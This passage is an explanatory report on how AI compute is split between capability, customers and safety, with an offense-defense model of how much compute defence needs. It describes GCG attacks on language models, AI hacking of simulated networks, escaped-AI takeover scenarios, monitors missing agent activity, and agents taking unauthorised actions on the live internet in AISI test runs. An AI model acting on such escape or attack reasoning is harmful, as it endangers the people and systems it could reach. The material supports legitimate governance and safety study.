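# Directing a large share of the world's AI compute to safety and governance

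## What is the world's AI compute used for, and how much goes to safety?

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). It comes from specialised chips in data centres and is usually measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. A company with more compute can train stronger models, test more ideas and serve more customers. Large AI developers spend more on compute than on anything else.

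The same chips can be used for work meant to keep AI safe, such as experiments on how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, monitoring AI agents for misbehaviour, searching software for flaws before attackers find them, and testing models on behalf of governments. Some plans for safe AI assume a great deal of such work. These plans depend on cautious companies and governments having far more computing power than people who would misuse AI, or than an AI system that escapes control. In the second half of 2026, researchers and companies began to argue in detail about how much of the world's compute should go to safety and governance, who should give it up, and how anyone outside a company would know how much it was contributing.

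Those arguments start from how compute is divided now, but there is little public evidence of this. The evidence consists of rough estimates of who holds the chips, a few company accounts, and one lab's measurement of how much of its research compute went to safety in a single week.

### Uses that compete for the same chips

Training makes or improves a model, and inference runs a finished model to answer questions, write code or do other work. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, do both and can largely move chips between the two. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in its filing for a stock market listing, quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, sorts a lab's compute into three uses that compete for the same chip-hours: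 serving customers, developing stronger models and making those models safer.

Serving customers means running trained models for them (inference), whether or not they pay. Capability research makes models more capable, and consists of experimenting with algorithms, producing and filtering data, and training models. Safety research is meant to make models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and testing for dangerous behaviour.

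AI compute also has protective and governance uses. Protective use means running defences, such as monitoring AI agents, blocking misuse or repairing software. Governance use means evaluating models, auditing companies, verifying agreements or supporting public decisions about AI. Safety research produces knowledge that can also protect later models, whereas a monitor protects only while it runs, so it needs chips for as long as there is something to watch.

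Training and inference don't correspond neatly to research and serving customers, because labs also run a great deal of inference for themselves. They use coding agents to write software, and reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, needs inference to generate the attempts. A company can also train new models on the answers its current model gives to customers, so the same inference can both serve customers and produce training data.

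Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs publish regular reports of their compute use, and they sort workloads mainly by purpose. They illustrate the format with hypothetical figures for an invented lab. Capability research and development takes 64 percent of its compute, and serving customers takes 19 percent. Another 2 percent also serves customers but feeds back into training. Classifiers that check for misuse take 4 percent, research and development with minimal effect on capability takes 4 percent, and 7 percent sits idle as spares, downtime or racks not yet in service. The list is useful, particularly because it includes idle chips, which are easy to forget. A lab that left them out of its total would report a higher share for everything else.

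### Who holds the chips

The best public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. Because chips differ in speed, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures compute in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, but not all were running yet. If chips take one quarter to get from sale to operation, which is Epoch AI's reference case, about 16 million were running. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were.

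OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 1.7 million, or 10 to 15 percent of the operating total. Anthropic probably had a million or more. Together they used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute. Elon Musk's xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000.

The shares held by Google's and Meta's frontier labs are harder to estimate. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips and Meta about a tenth, but both companies use them for much besides frontier models. Google rents computing to outside customers, and Meta's chips also select the ads and posts that people see on Instagram. Epoch AI guesses that each lab has roughly half of its parent company's chips, or about 15 percent of the world total for the two labs combined. Even with these two labs included, the five best-supplied frontier developers had less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI warns that these estimates are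 more tentative than its usual data, and the figures for Google and Meta rest on the weakest evidence.

No one has a full breakdown of the remainder. It probably goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), recommender systems, and AI for images, sound, biology and robotics. The debate about safety shares is almost entirely about frontier labs, but a rule that covered only the five labs would have missed more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

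That may change quickly. OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold a year, from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably growing even faster than OpenAI. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it has since agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

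Epoch AI calculates that if this gap lasted, and two labs with 20 percent of the world's compute quadrupled their supply every year while the world total tripled, their share would grow by a third annually. It would double in about two and a half years and reach some 80 percent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration, and there is good reason to doubt that the labs would get that far, because as they approach the whole supply, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already nearing $1 trillion a year in 2026. Still, compute seems to be concentrating, which makes the internal decisions of two or three companies matter more each year.

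### The share Anthropic measured

The share of compute that goes to safety is meaningful only if the total is stated. Three totals come up in the debate: all the AI compute in the world, all the compute that one lab uses, and the compute that the lab uses for research and development (R&D).

Shares of a lab's total compute can't be compared directly with shares of its R&D compute, which excludes serving customers. Gan's model begins with a lab that puts 5 percent of its total compute into safety research, 50 percent into capability research and 45 percent into serving customers. Anthropic has measured a safety share of about 6 percent, but of R&D compute only. On that basis, the safety share in Gan's lab is 5 parts in 55, or about 9 percent, which is one and a half times Anthropic's. Comparing the 5 percent directly with Anthropic's 6 percent would wrongly suggest that Gan's lab puts a slightly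 smaller share into safety.

Anthropic published the measurement on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. The company offered three measurements that such an effort could use: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. It included compute partly because "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

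Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI rather than people used about 12 percent that week. The two shares can't be added together, because a safety experiment run by an AI agent could count toward both. Anthropic says it would expect the shares to change if labs agreed to slow down, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

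The 6 percent figure depends heavily on how experiments are classified, and many serve two purposes. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully, for example, can make it both safer and more useful to customers. Dean and Larsen would count an activity as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also favor a broad definition. They would rather label harmless work as capability research than miss actual capability research, because they want a definition that could support a legal or voluntary cap, and a company under a cap would have a strong incentive to relabel its projects. They accept that no workable definition will track the true effect of each activity. They point out that the simplest robust rule would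 count everything a lab does as capability work, but a company under the cap could not then use its remaining compute for safety.

Counting only R&D with minimal capability effects as safety work gives a low safety share by design. A company that wanted credit for its safety work would use a broader definition, and could do so honestly. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical lab, R&D with minimal capability effects is 4 parts of 68, or just under 6 percent of all R&D. If another 5 parts were dual-purpose experiments that the lab had classified as capability work, counting them as safety would raise the share to 13 percent.

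Safeguard classifiers, the models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones, pose a similar problem. They protect people, but they run alongside customer traffic and produce no research. Dean and Larsen put them in a separate category. If their invented lab instead counted its classifiers as safety R&D, its safety share would rise from 6 percent to 11 percent (8 parts of 72), even though its chips would be doing the same work. Two labs could therefore publish very different safety shares while doing much the same things. Comparing them would require a common rule for dual-purpose work and for classifiers, and preferably an outside check like the independent audits Lifland (2026) calls for in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

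One week is also a short period to measure, because a single training run can occupy a large part of the chips. If Anthropic's capability research had used half as much compute that week and its safety teams had used the same amount, the safety share would have been 6 parts in 53, or 11 percent. A year of such figures would be much better evidence of the company's priorities than a single one.

Even a perfect figure would not measure effort. Research needs people, or AI agents doing the work of people, as well as machines. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains how each limits the other: a team short of chips cannot test its ideas, and chips are of little use until someone thinks of a good experiment. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which

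software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab assigns 20 percent of its research labour and 6 percent of its R&D compute to safety, and the rest to capability. The ratio of safety compute to capability compute is then 6 to 94, or 6.4 percent. When labour is included, Greenblatt's formula gives the safety side about 13.5 percent of the capability side's research input, more than twice the ratio for compute alone. The formula concerns software progress, and safety research may well follow a different one, but the basic point holds under any reasonable formula. Some safety work, such as devising a good test or reading through a model's reasoning, takes a lot of thought and little compute, so measuring it by its share of compute will always make it look small.

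### What company accounts add

Converting a share of a lab's R&D compute into a share of its total compute requires knowing how much of the total goes to R&D. Financial accounts help estimate this, although they are in dollars instead of chip-hours.

Epoch AI has compared spending on R&D compute and inference compute at three companies. For Anthropic, it relied on press reports, which put training at $4.1 billion in 2025 and implied about $2.7 billion for inference, so R&D took about 60 percent of the combined amount. For the Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai, it used the documents both companies published when they listed their shares in January 2026. Minimax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year.

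Anthropic's accounts became public with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Gan reports, based on the filing's financial statements, that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, so most of the spending in both periods went to other uses.

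| Company and period | What the share covers | Share of compute spending | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | R&D | about 75% | Gan |
| OpenAI, 2025 | R&D | about 50% | Gan |
| Anthropic, 2025 | R&D | about 60% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | everything except paying customers | at least 62% | Gan |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | everything except paying customers | at least 73% | Gan |
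| Minimax, first three quarters of 2025 | R&D | about 79% | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | R&D | about 95% | Epoch AI |

The 73 percent covers research and model development, but also Anthropic's internal use of its models and serving free users. Some of it is safety work. The true share of capability research could therefore be much lower, as Gan acknowledges. Still, paying customers get the smaller part of Anthropic's compute, so research at this frontier lab is more than a sideline to serving them.

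Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This is probably the company's whole compute bill, since Epoch AI cites reports of about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. If so, at most $2.4 billion of compute served paying customers and at least $6.5 billion went to other uses.

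The table also shows that the split differs between labs and changes quickly. OpenAI's R&D share fell from about three quarters to about half in a year. At Anthropic, the share not used to serve paying customers seems to have grown, but we can't be sure because both figures are lower bounds. The smaller companies with few customers spend nearly everything on R&D. Any calculation that assumes a constant R&D share will be out of date within months.

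### What other labs have disclosed

Anthropic's 6 percent appears to be the only measured safety share that a frontier lab has published. Other companies have released information that helps estimate total compute, but not how it is split between capability and safety.

The data centres OpenAI rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to the company. Epoch AI derived its estimates of OpenAI's chips from those figures. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in compute overhead (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That overhead is added to other work and used for protection rather than research, so it cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's research share.

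Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, but that division both rents chips to outsiders and runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers, so the figure doesn't show how much goes to each use. Outside analysts estimate that Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems in mid-2025. The company has since shifted heavily towards frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates xAI's compute mainly from what it knows about two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, but the size of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are used for.

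Labs have become less open about individual models as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Outsiders can still estimate how much compute a training run used, but they have no comparable way to estimate how much went to safety, because safety work doesn't result in a product they could examine.

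### From one lab's research budget to the world's chips

With these pieces it is possible to follow Anthropic's 6 percent from the smallest total to the largest. The calculation needs two assumptions. The first is that R&D takes 60 percent of Anthropic's compute, as it did of the company's compute spending in 2025. The second is that Anthropic has one million H100 equivalents out of 16 million in the world, which is the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. The July 2026 safety share then gives

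0.06 × 0.60 × (1 ÷ 16) = 0.00225.

| Total | Size in H100 equivalents | Anthropic's safety research as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D compute | 600,000 (assumed) | 6% (measured) |
| All of Anthropic's compute | 1 million (assumed) | 3.6% |
| The world's AI compute | 16 million (estimated) | about 0.2% |

The safety work is the same in every row, about 36,000 H100 equivalents. Its share falls from 1 in 17 to about 1 in 440 because the total grows.

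The inputs come from different dates, so the last row is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, though a fairly robust one. If R&D took 73 percent of Anthropic's compute, the share not used to serve paying customers in early 2026, safety's share of the whole lab's compute would rise only to 4.4 percent. At that rate, Anthropic would need nearly 23 percent of the world's AI compute for its safety research to reach 1 percent of the world total.

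Even if all five frontier labs matched Anthropic and spent 3.6 percent of their compute on safety research, that research would use only 1.8 percent of the world's AI compute. This assumes that the five labs have half of the world's supply, which is more than Epoch AI thinks they had. There is no evidence on whether the other labs match Anthropic. The estimate also leaves out protective uses and any safety research at universities, government institutes and smaller companies, for which no one has published comparable figures.

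A small share can still be a large quantity. Those 36,000 H100 equivalents are about a third of all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2023. If the July share held for the whole first half of 2026 and spending was proportional to chip use, Anthropic spent between $300 million and $400 million on compute for safety research in those six months. Because the stock of compute keeps growing, a constant share amounts to more compute every year. At OpenAI's recent pace of growth, a lab that kept its safety share constant would have four times as much safety compute after twelve months, though its compute for capability research would have grown just as fast.

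The concentration of chips in a few labs also affects the last row. Anthropic and OpenAI together use 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute, so if both devoted 3.6 percent of their compute to safety, that would be roughly 0.6 percent of the world total. If their combined share rose to the 80 percent in Epoch AI's illustration, the same decision by the two companies would direct almost 3 percent of the world's compute to safety.

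## Why is a lead in compute no protection by itself?

If a few cautious companies hold most of the chips, it is tempting to think that everyone else is fairly safe. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a careful version of this hope. They start from the falling cost of training. Training a model to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. Chips had become cheaper per operation, and better algorithms needed fewer operations. They write the performance p that an investment of i dollars buys as

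p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time.

As chips and algorithms improve, any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move on to abilities that nobody had before. Suppose that models above a certain level can find unknown flaws in software. The largest investor gets such a model first, a medium-sized company some time later, and eventually an individual with a modest budget. By then the largest investor has a much better model and has had time to find and repair the flaws that weaker models can now exploit.

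The lead in model quality shrinks if models approach a ceiling, where further gains make little practical difference. Pilz and colleagues think the big investors could still defend effectively, because they could run more copies of a model, or faster ones, than an attacker. On this view, the owner of most of the chips sees dangerous abilities earlier and can run more copies for defense afterwards.

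Events in 2026 fit the first half of this argument quite well. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at attacking software, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. By late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Such a head start is short, though. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared the best open-weight models with closed ones on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in July 2026 the open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. One AISI test simulates an attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human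 expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April, and an open-weight model, Kimi K3, finished it once in ten attempts in July, according to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026). The simulated network has no active defenders, so neither result shows that these models could break into a well-guarded company.

A few months' lead protects people only if someone uses it to develop defensive measures. Pilz and colleagues write that large investors may not do this voluntarily, and that governments may have to contract them to do it.

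### How much of the lead has to go to defence

A simple model makes the missing premise explicit. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured all of its terms. Let R be the compute advantage, the ratio of the defending side's compute to the attacker's. (The same ratio could describe countries, such as the US lead over China.) The defending side puts a share s of its compute into running defences, and the attacker puts a share a of its own into attacking. Stopping one unit of attack takes k units of defence. Defence then holds when

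sR ≥ ka, which means s ≥ ka/R.

Suppose the cautious side has 90 percent of the compute and the attacker has 10 percent, so R = 9, and the attacker uses half of its compute. If stopping an attack takes twice as much compute as mounting it (k = 2), the cautious side needs to put 2 × 0.5 ÷ 9, or about 11 percent, of its compute into defence. If k = 10, it needs about 56 percent. A 1 percent share is too small in both cases. Counting the attacker's total compute as 1 unit, that share supplies 0.09 units of defence, while stopping the attack takes 1 unit if k = 2 and 5 units if k = 10. A 1 percent share would be enough only if k were 0.18 or less, so that stopping an attack took less than a fifth of the compute used to mount it.

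| Compute advantage (R) | Share needed if k = 2 | If k = 10 | If k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11% | 56% | impossible |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | impossible |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 50% |

The table assumes that the attacker uses half of its compute. This may favor the defender, because a criminal group or an escaped AI has no customers to serve and could put nearly all of its compute into an attack. If the attacker used all of it (a = 1), every figure would double, and at R = 9 and k = 10 even all of the cautious side's compute would not be enough.

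The safety share a lab needs also depends heavily on who the attacker is. If a gang with 1,000 H100 equivalents attacks a lab with a million, R is 1,000, and half a percent of the lab's chips might be enough. Against a rival company, or an AI that has taken over a large data centre, R could easily be in single digits. So no safety share is adequate in general, and people who disagree about whether 1 percent is hopeless or ample may have different attackers in mind.

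In this model, s covers only compute that runs defences, not safety research. Anthropic puts roughly 3.6 percent of its total compute into safety research. Even if the whole cautious side put that share into defence, it would hold at R = 9 only for k below about 0.65.

### What a unit of defence costs

Of the four terms, k is the hardest to pin down, partly because it depends on what the defender has to achieve. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked the other team's machines while repairing their own. The defending agents patched successfully in 54.3 percent of cases, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3 percent. However, a patch is of little use if it takes the service offline. The defenders' success rate was 23.9 percent when they had to keep the service available, and 15.2 percent when they had to keep out every intruder. Neither of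 these two rates differs significantly from the attackers' rate. k could therefore look smaller or larger depending on which of these outcomes a company cares about, and most companies care about all of them.

More defensive compute also doesn't reliably improve defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents on hacking challenges and on investigations, where the agent searches security logs to work out what an intruder did. In the investigations, one model made over 100 tool calls (searches and similar actions) and still levelled off at a lower accuracy than others. Choosing the right searches mattered more than making many. Once a defender reaches such a plateau, extra chips add nothing and k is effectively unlimited.

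Some attacks cost far less to carry out than to defend against. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in the patches they submit to software projects. Attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defences caught only around 62 percent of the attempts. That ratio covers all costs, and much of the cost of defending is presumably human reviewers' time, so k measured in compute alone may be much lower than 1,000. But if k were anywhere near 1,000, a ninefold lead in compute would be useless.

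### What happens when both sides double their compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how attack and defence scale against each other. The attacks were inputs written to make a language model give a wrong or forbidden answer. They tested two families of models, with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most of the tasks were classification, such as telling spam from ordinary email, because it is easy to tell whether an attack on a classifier has worked.

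The attacker adds a short string of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads, to an input that the model had classified correctly. In the strongest of the three attacks, called GCG, a program changes the string step by step, using the model's internal signals to find changes that push the model towards the wrong answer. More steps take more compute and make the attack stronger. The defence is adversarial training, in which the researchers attack the model, add the attacked examples to a pool, train the model on a mixture of these and clean examples, and repeat.

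Adversarial training works very well at first. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds cut it to below 5 percent for models of every size. Howe and colleagues then compared how much compute each side needed to keep the success rate at 2 percent. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its compute for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double its own to maintain that rate, so the attack succeeds more often if both sides double their compute.

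This means k rises as both sides use more compute. If the attack compute A needed to keep that success rate grows as D^β, where D is the defence compute and β is below 1, then D has to grow as A^(1/β). With β = 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, an attacker with ten times the compute forces the defender to use about 18 times as much, so k rises by almost 80 percent. A defender with a constant share of a growing total would fall behind even if R never changed.

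Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, but more compute overall, because each round used more. A large model that started out more robust kept its advantage during training but did not widen it. Larger models also took more compute to attack, and when attack and defense compute were compared, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation, since no model in their data had reached that point.

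The defender also has an advantage, because adversarial training uses compute once per model, while an attacker of this kind needs compute for each input. In one experiment, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training compute on a single example succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. That training took as much compute as ten such attacks, and its effect would last through millions of them. For a widely used model, k could therefore be far below 1, despite the unfavourable growth rate.

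That holds only while attackers use the methods the defender trained against. Protection against GCG carried over to a different, weaker attack. In the larger models, most of the protection also remained when the attack string was near the end of the input instead of at the very end. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning.

These experiments are now dated. The largest models were small by 2026 standards, and the study tested one defence alone, whereas companies now combine several, including safeguard classifiers. Newer measurements come mainly from cybersecurity, where models carry out both the attacks and the repairs.

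### More compute or a better model?

When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model kept getting further as its token budget grew. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, concluded that to make a system safe, its owner has to use more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will use exploiting them. He compared this to cryptocurrencies in which whoever does the most computation wins, and wrote that "you don't get points for being clever." If he is right, k is at least slightly above 1 for any one system. It is higher for a company with a hundred separate systems, because the company must search them all, while an attacker can pick one.

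The programmer who blogs as antirez rejects the comparison between finding bugs and solving a cryptocurrency puzzle. Someone who keeps computing is certain to solve the puzzle eventually, but a model that keeps searching a piece of code runs out of new paths to explore, and is then limited by its intelligence. His example is a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that arises only when a missing check, a number that overflows and a supposedly impossible branch in the code combine. A weak model may flag one of these as suspicious, but in his view it would never understand how they combine, however long it ran. He concludes that better models, and earlier access to them, will decide the outcome.

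In AISI's measurements, more compute clearly helps, but it helps the side with the better model most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, for instance, kept up with a stronger closed model until step 11 of the simulated network attack and then stalled.

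Additional compute also brings diminishing returns. In an earlier analysis of hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Nine times as many tokens is only a little over three doublings, so an attacker with a ninth of the defender's budget may still have a reasonable chance of breaking into any one system.

If antirez is even partly right, some of the protection that a lead offers comes from training stronger models, which counts as zero defence in the ka/R model. A frontier lab could fairly say that its capability research helps keep defenders ahead, but only if defenders get the stronger model early and use it, as in Project Glasswing. And if the recent gap persists, models that anyone can download will, within months, match the ones that labs train this year.

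### Why the stronger side may still fail

So far we have assumed that the defender can use its compute as it likes. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted this before any of these measurements existed. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do roughly whatever people can) would in many scenarios fail to stop one that had escaped control.

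One of his reasons is that people may not trust their own AI. An owner who can't be sure what a system is aiming at will restrict what it can access and check what it does, while the escaped AI has no such limits. If the restrictions halve what each unit of defensive compute achieves, k doubles, and in the worked example the necessary share rises from 11 to 22 percent. Pilz and colleagues also worry that a hard-to-control AI would be hard to use for defence. They add that some defences would need access to sensitive networks or private messages, which people might refuse for good reasons.

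Such mistrust had a solid basis in 2026. Crosley reports that in 10 of 122 runs of one AISI hacking test, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The developers' safeguards against hacking were off in these runs, and AISI found no resulting harm. Still, a hospital that reads about these runs may hesitate to let a similar agent repair its network unsupervised.

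Byrnes also points to limited resources, which keep s low in the model, and to an imbalance between attack and defence, which makes k high. Biology may be the worst case. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not be enough to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

Byrnes thinks that better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society would probably not be enough. He considers three drastic remedies but thinks none is likely to happen: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that humans could no longer correct, or building an enormous defence system after a catastrophe had made people willing to accept it. His argument relies on scenarios and is most convincing for an opponent who needs to succeed only once. A defence that occasionally fails is still well worth having against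 ordinary criminals.

Existential Risks Observatory's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that a defensive AI has to obey the law, while an escaped AI can hack into other people's servers and hire helpers with stolen money. The defender has some advantages, such as lawful funds and the cooperation of the authorities. But the post also argues that an attacker who wins in any one domain sufficient for a takeover defeats the whole defence, however strong it is elsewhere.

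Suppose, in the model, that an attacker could strike through software, biology or the manipulation of people, and that k = 2 in each. A defender that doesn't know which one the attacker will choose, and must prepare for all three separately, needs 11 percent of its compute for each, or 33 percent in total. If it could wait and move the same chips to wherever the attack came, 11 percent would be enough.

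R may also change. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that once many parties have AGIs that can improve themselves, whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding and rapidly growing stronger. The defender can use its lead only after noticing the attacker, and by then the lead may be much smaller than nine to one.

### Defences that someone buys once

The model assumes that every unit of attack must be met with fresh units of defence. Much of software security doesn't work this way, because once a programmer has repaired a flaw in a shared library, every program that installs the new version is permanently safe from that flaw. Breunig makes this point about open-source software, where many companies can share the cost of searching for flaws. But he adds that a flaw in widely used code is worth more to attackers, so they will search harder too.

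In *AI Safety Paradox*, Socher argues optimistically that cheaper intelligence could let defenders close every weak point in a system. Suppose the system has a large but finite number of weak points, N_d. A defender with budget B_d, who pays c to close each one, can close B_d/c of them. As intelligence gets cheaper, c falls until B_d/c reaches N_d and the attacker has nothing left to exploit, even if attacking is cheaper than defending. Socher says the argument fails if the number of weak points is infinite, or if costs fall for attackers but not for defenders.

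There is some evidence that c is already low. AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and all of them found something worth fixing. Crosley reports that one found a five-step attack route for less than £150 in tokens. At such prices, many organisations could afford a thorough search without anyone redirecting a noticeable share of the world's compute.

Defences that only need to be built once still have to be finished in time. Suppose the attacker has one unit of compute a month, the cautious side has nine, and closing every weak point takes three units in total. If the cautious side is 7 months ahead, it must spend about 5 percent of its compute on this work to finish in time. If it is 4 months ahead, it must spend about 8 percent. At 1 percent, the work would take about 33 months. These figures are invented, but they show that a small share of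 compute can be enough to close every weak point eventually, but not before the lead runs out.

So one-off defences weaken the case for a large permanent share of compute where code changes slowly and people install repairs, but much less where programmers or their coding agents keep adding code with new flaws. antirez's argument also counts against Socher on this point, because even after one model has found every flaw it can, the search may have to start again when a better model appears.

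### Harms that need little compute

A lead in compute hardly limits who can build some dangerous systems, because they take so little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological tools of this size could help someone develop a weapon.

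Hacking is becoming cheap as well. Breunig estimated that one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost $12,500, but he priced every token at Mythos Preview's output rate, and output tokens cost the most. AISI later reported that runs of the same length cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's older models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of those models finished the attack, so the cost of a successful one is still unknown. In another case that Crosley describes, a researcher spent 20 minutes directing an open-weight model, which then worked for eight hours and turned a public patch for Chrome into a working attack on unpatched copies. This cost $20.40 at list prices.

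For an attack this small, ka/R is tiny. If an attacker uses a thousandth of its compute and k = 2, a defender with a ninefold lead needs only 0.02 percent of its own. Sometimes that is right, as with the Chrome attack, where the defence is to install the update, which takes almost no compute. But for a pathogen that someone has already released, there may be no k at all, because no number of chips can undo the release in time. Controlling the other things an attacker needs could help, and Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In cases like these, a lead in compute is unlikely to protect anyone, and the argument for a larger defensive share is weak.

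Cheap attacks are also hard to deter. The ka/R model treats the attacker's effort as fixed, whereas *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) makes it depend on what attacks cost and earn. A defender can then aim for the cheapest protection that makes attacking unprofitable, which may fall well short of stopping every attempt. The numbers in that paper are also illustrative. Deterrence should reduce the share of compute needed against thieves, at least while attacks cost something, but it helps much less against an attacker that isn't after money.

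### Compute that could switch to defence in time

The last objection to the model is that s is too narrow. A company that normally runs few defences could run many more during an attack by taking chips from training, so its training clusters would serve as a kind of reserve.

The value of the reserve depends on how quickly the company can switch it to defence. Suppose a company normally spends 1 percent of its compute on defence and can raise that to 50 percent, and an attack lasts ten days. If the switch takes two days, the average over the attack is about 40 percent, well above the 11 percent needed when R = 9 and k = 2. If it takes eight days, the average is 10.8 percent, just below the requirement. Even that figure is generous, because using an average assumes that a strong defence in the last two days makes up for a weak one in the first eight.

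The company must also notice the attack. When AISI tested its own platform, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity, according to Crosley, although a more advanced monitor identified some of it as abnormal. Some defence therefore has to run all the time, or nothing will trigger the switch.

Some work also can't be finished with chips alone. Anthropic says that finding vulnerabilities used to be the slow part of software security, and that the limit is now how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch them. According to the security company VulnCheck, five months into Project Glasswing only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached the software's maintainers and 0.8 percent had been patched. Redirecting more chips to software security in an emergency would mostly have added to this backlog, unless they were used to check findings and write patches.

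## Can more compute be turned into better safety research?

Safety researchers use chips to run experiments, such as training a small model to deceive people and then testing whether a monitor detects the deception. Increasingly, they also use chips to run AI systems that do part of the research, such as reading the literature, writing code and choosing what to try next.

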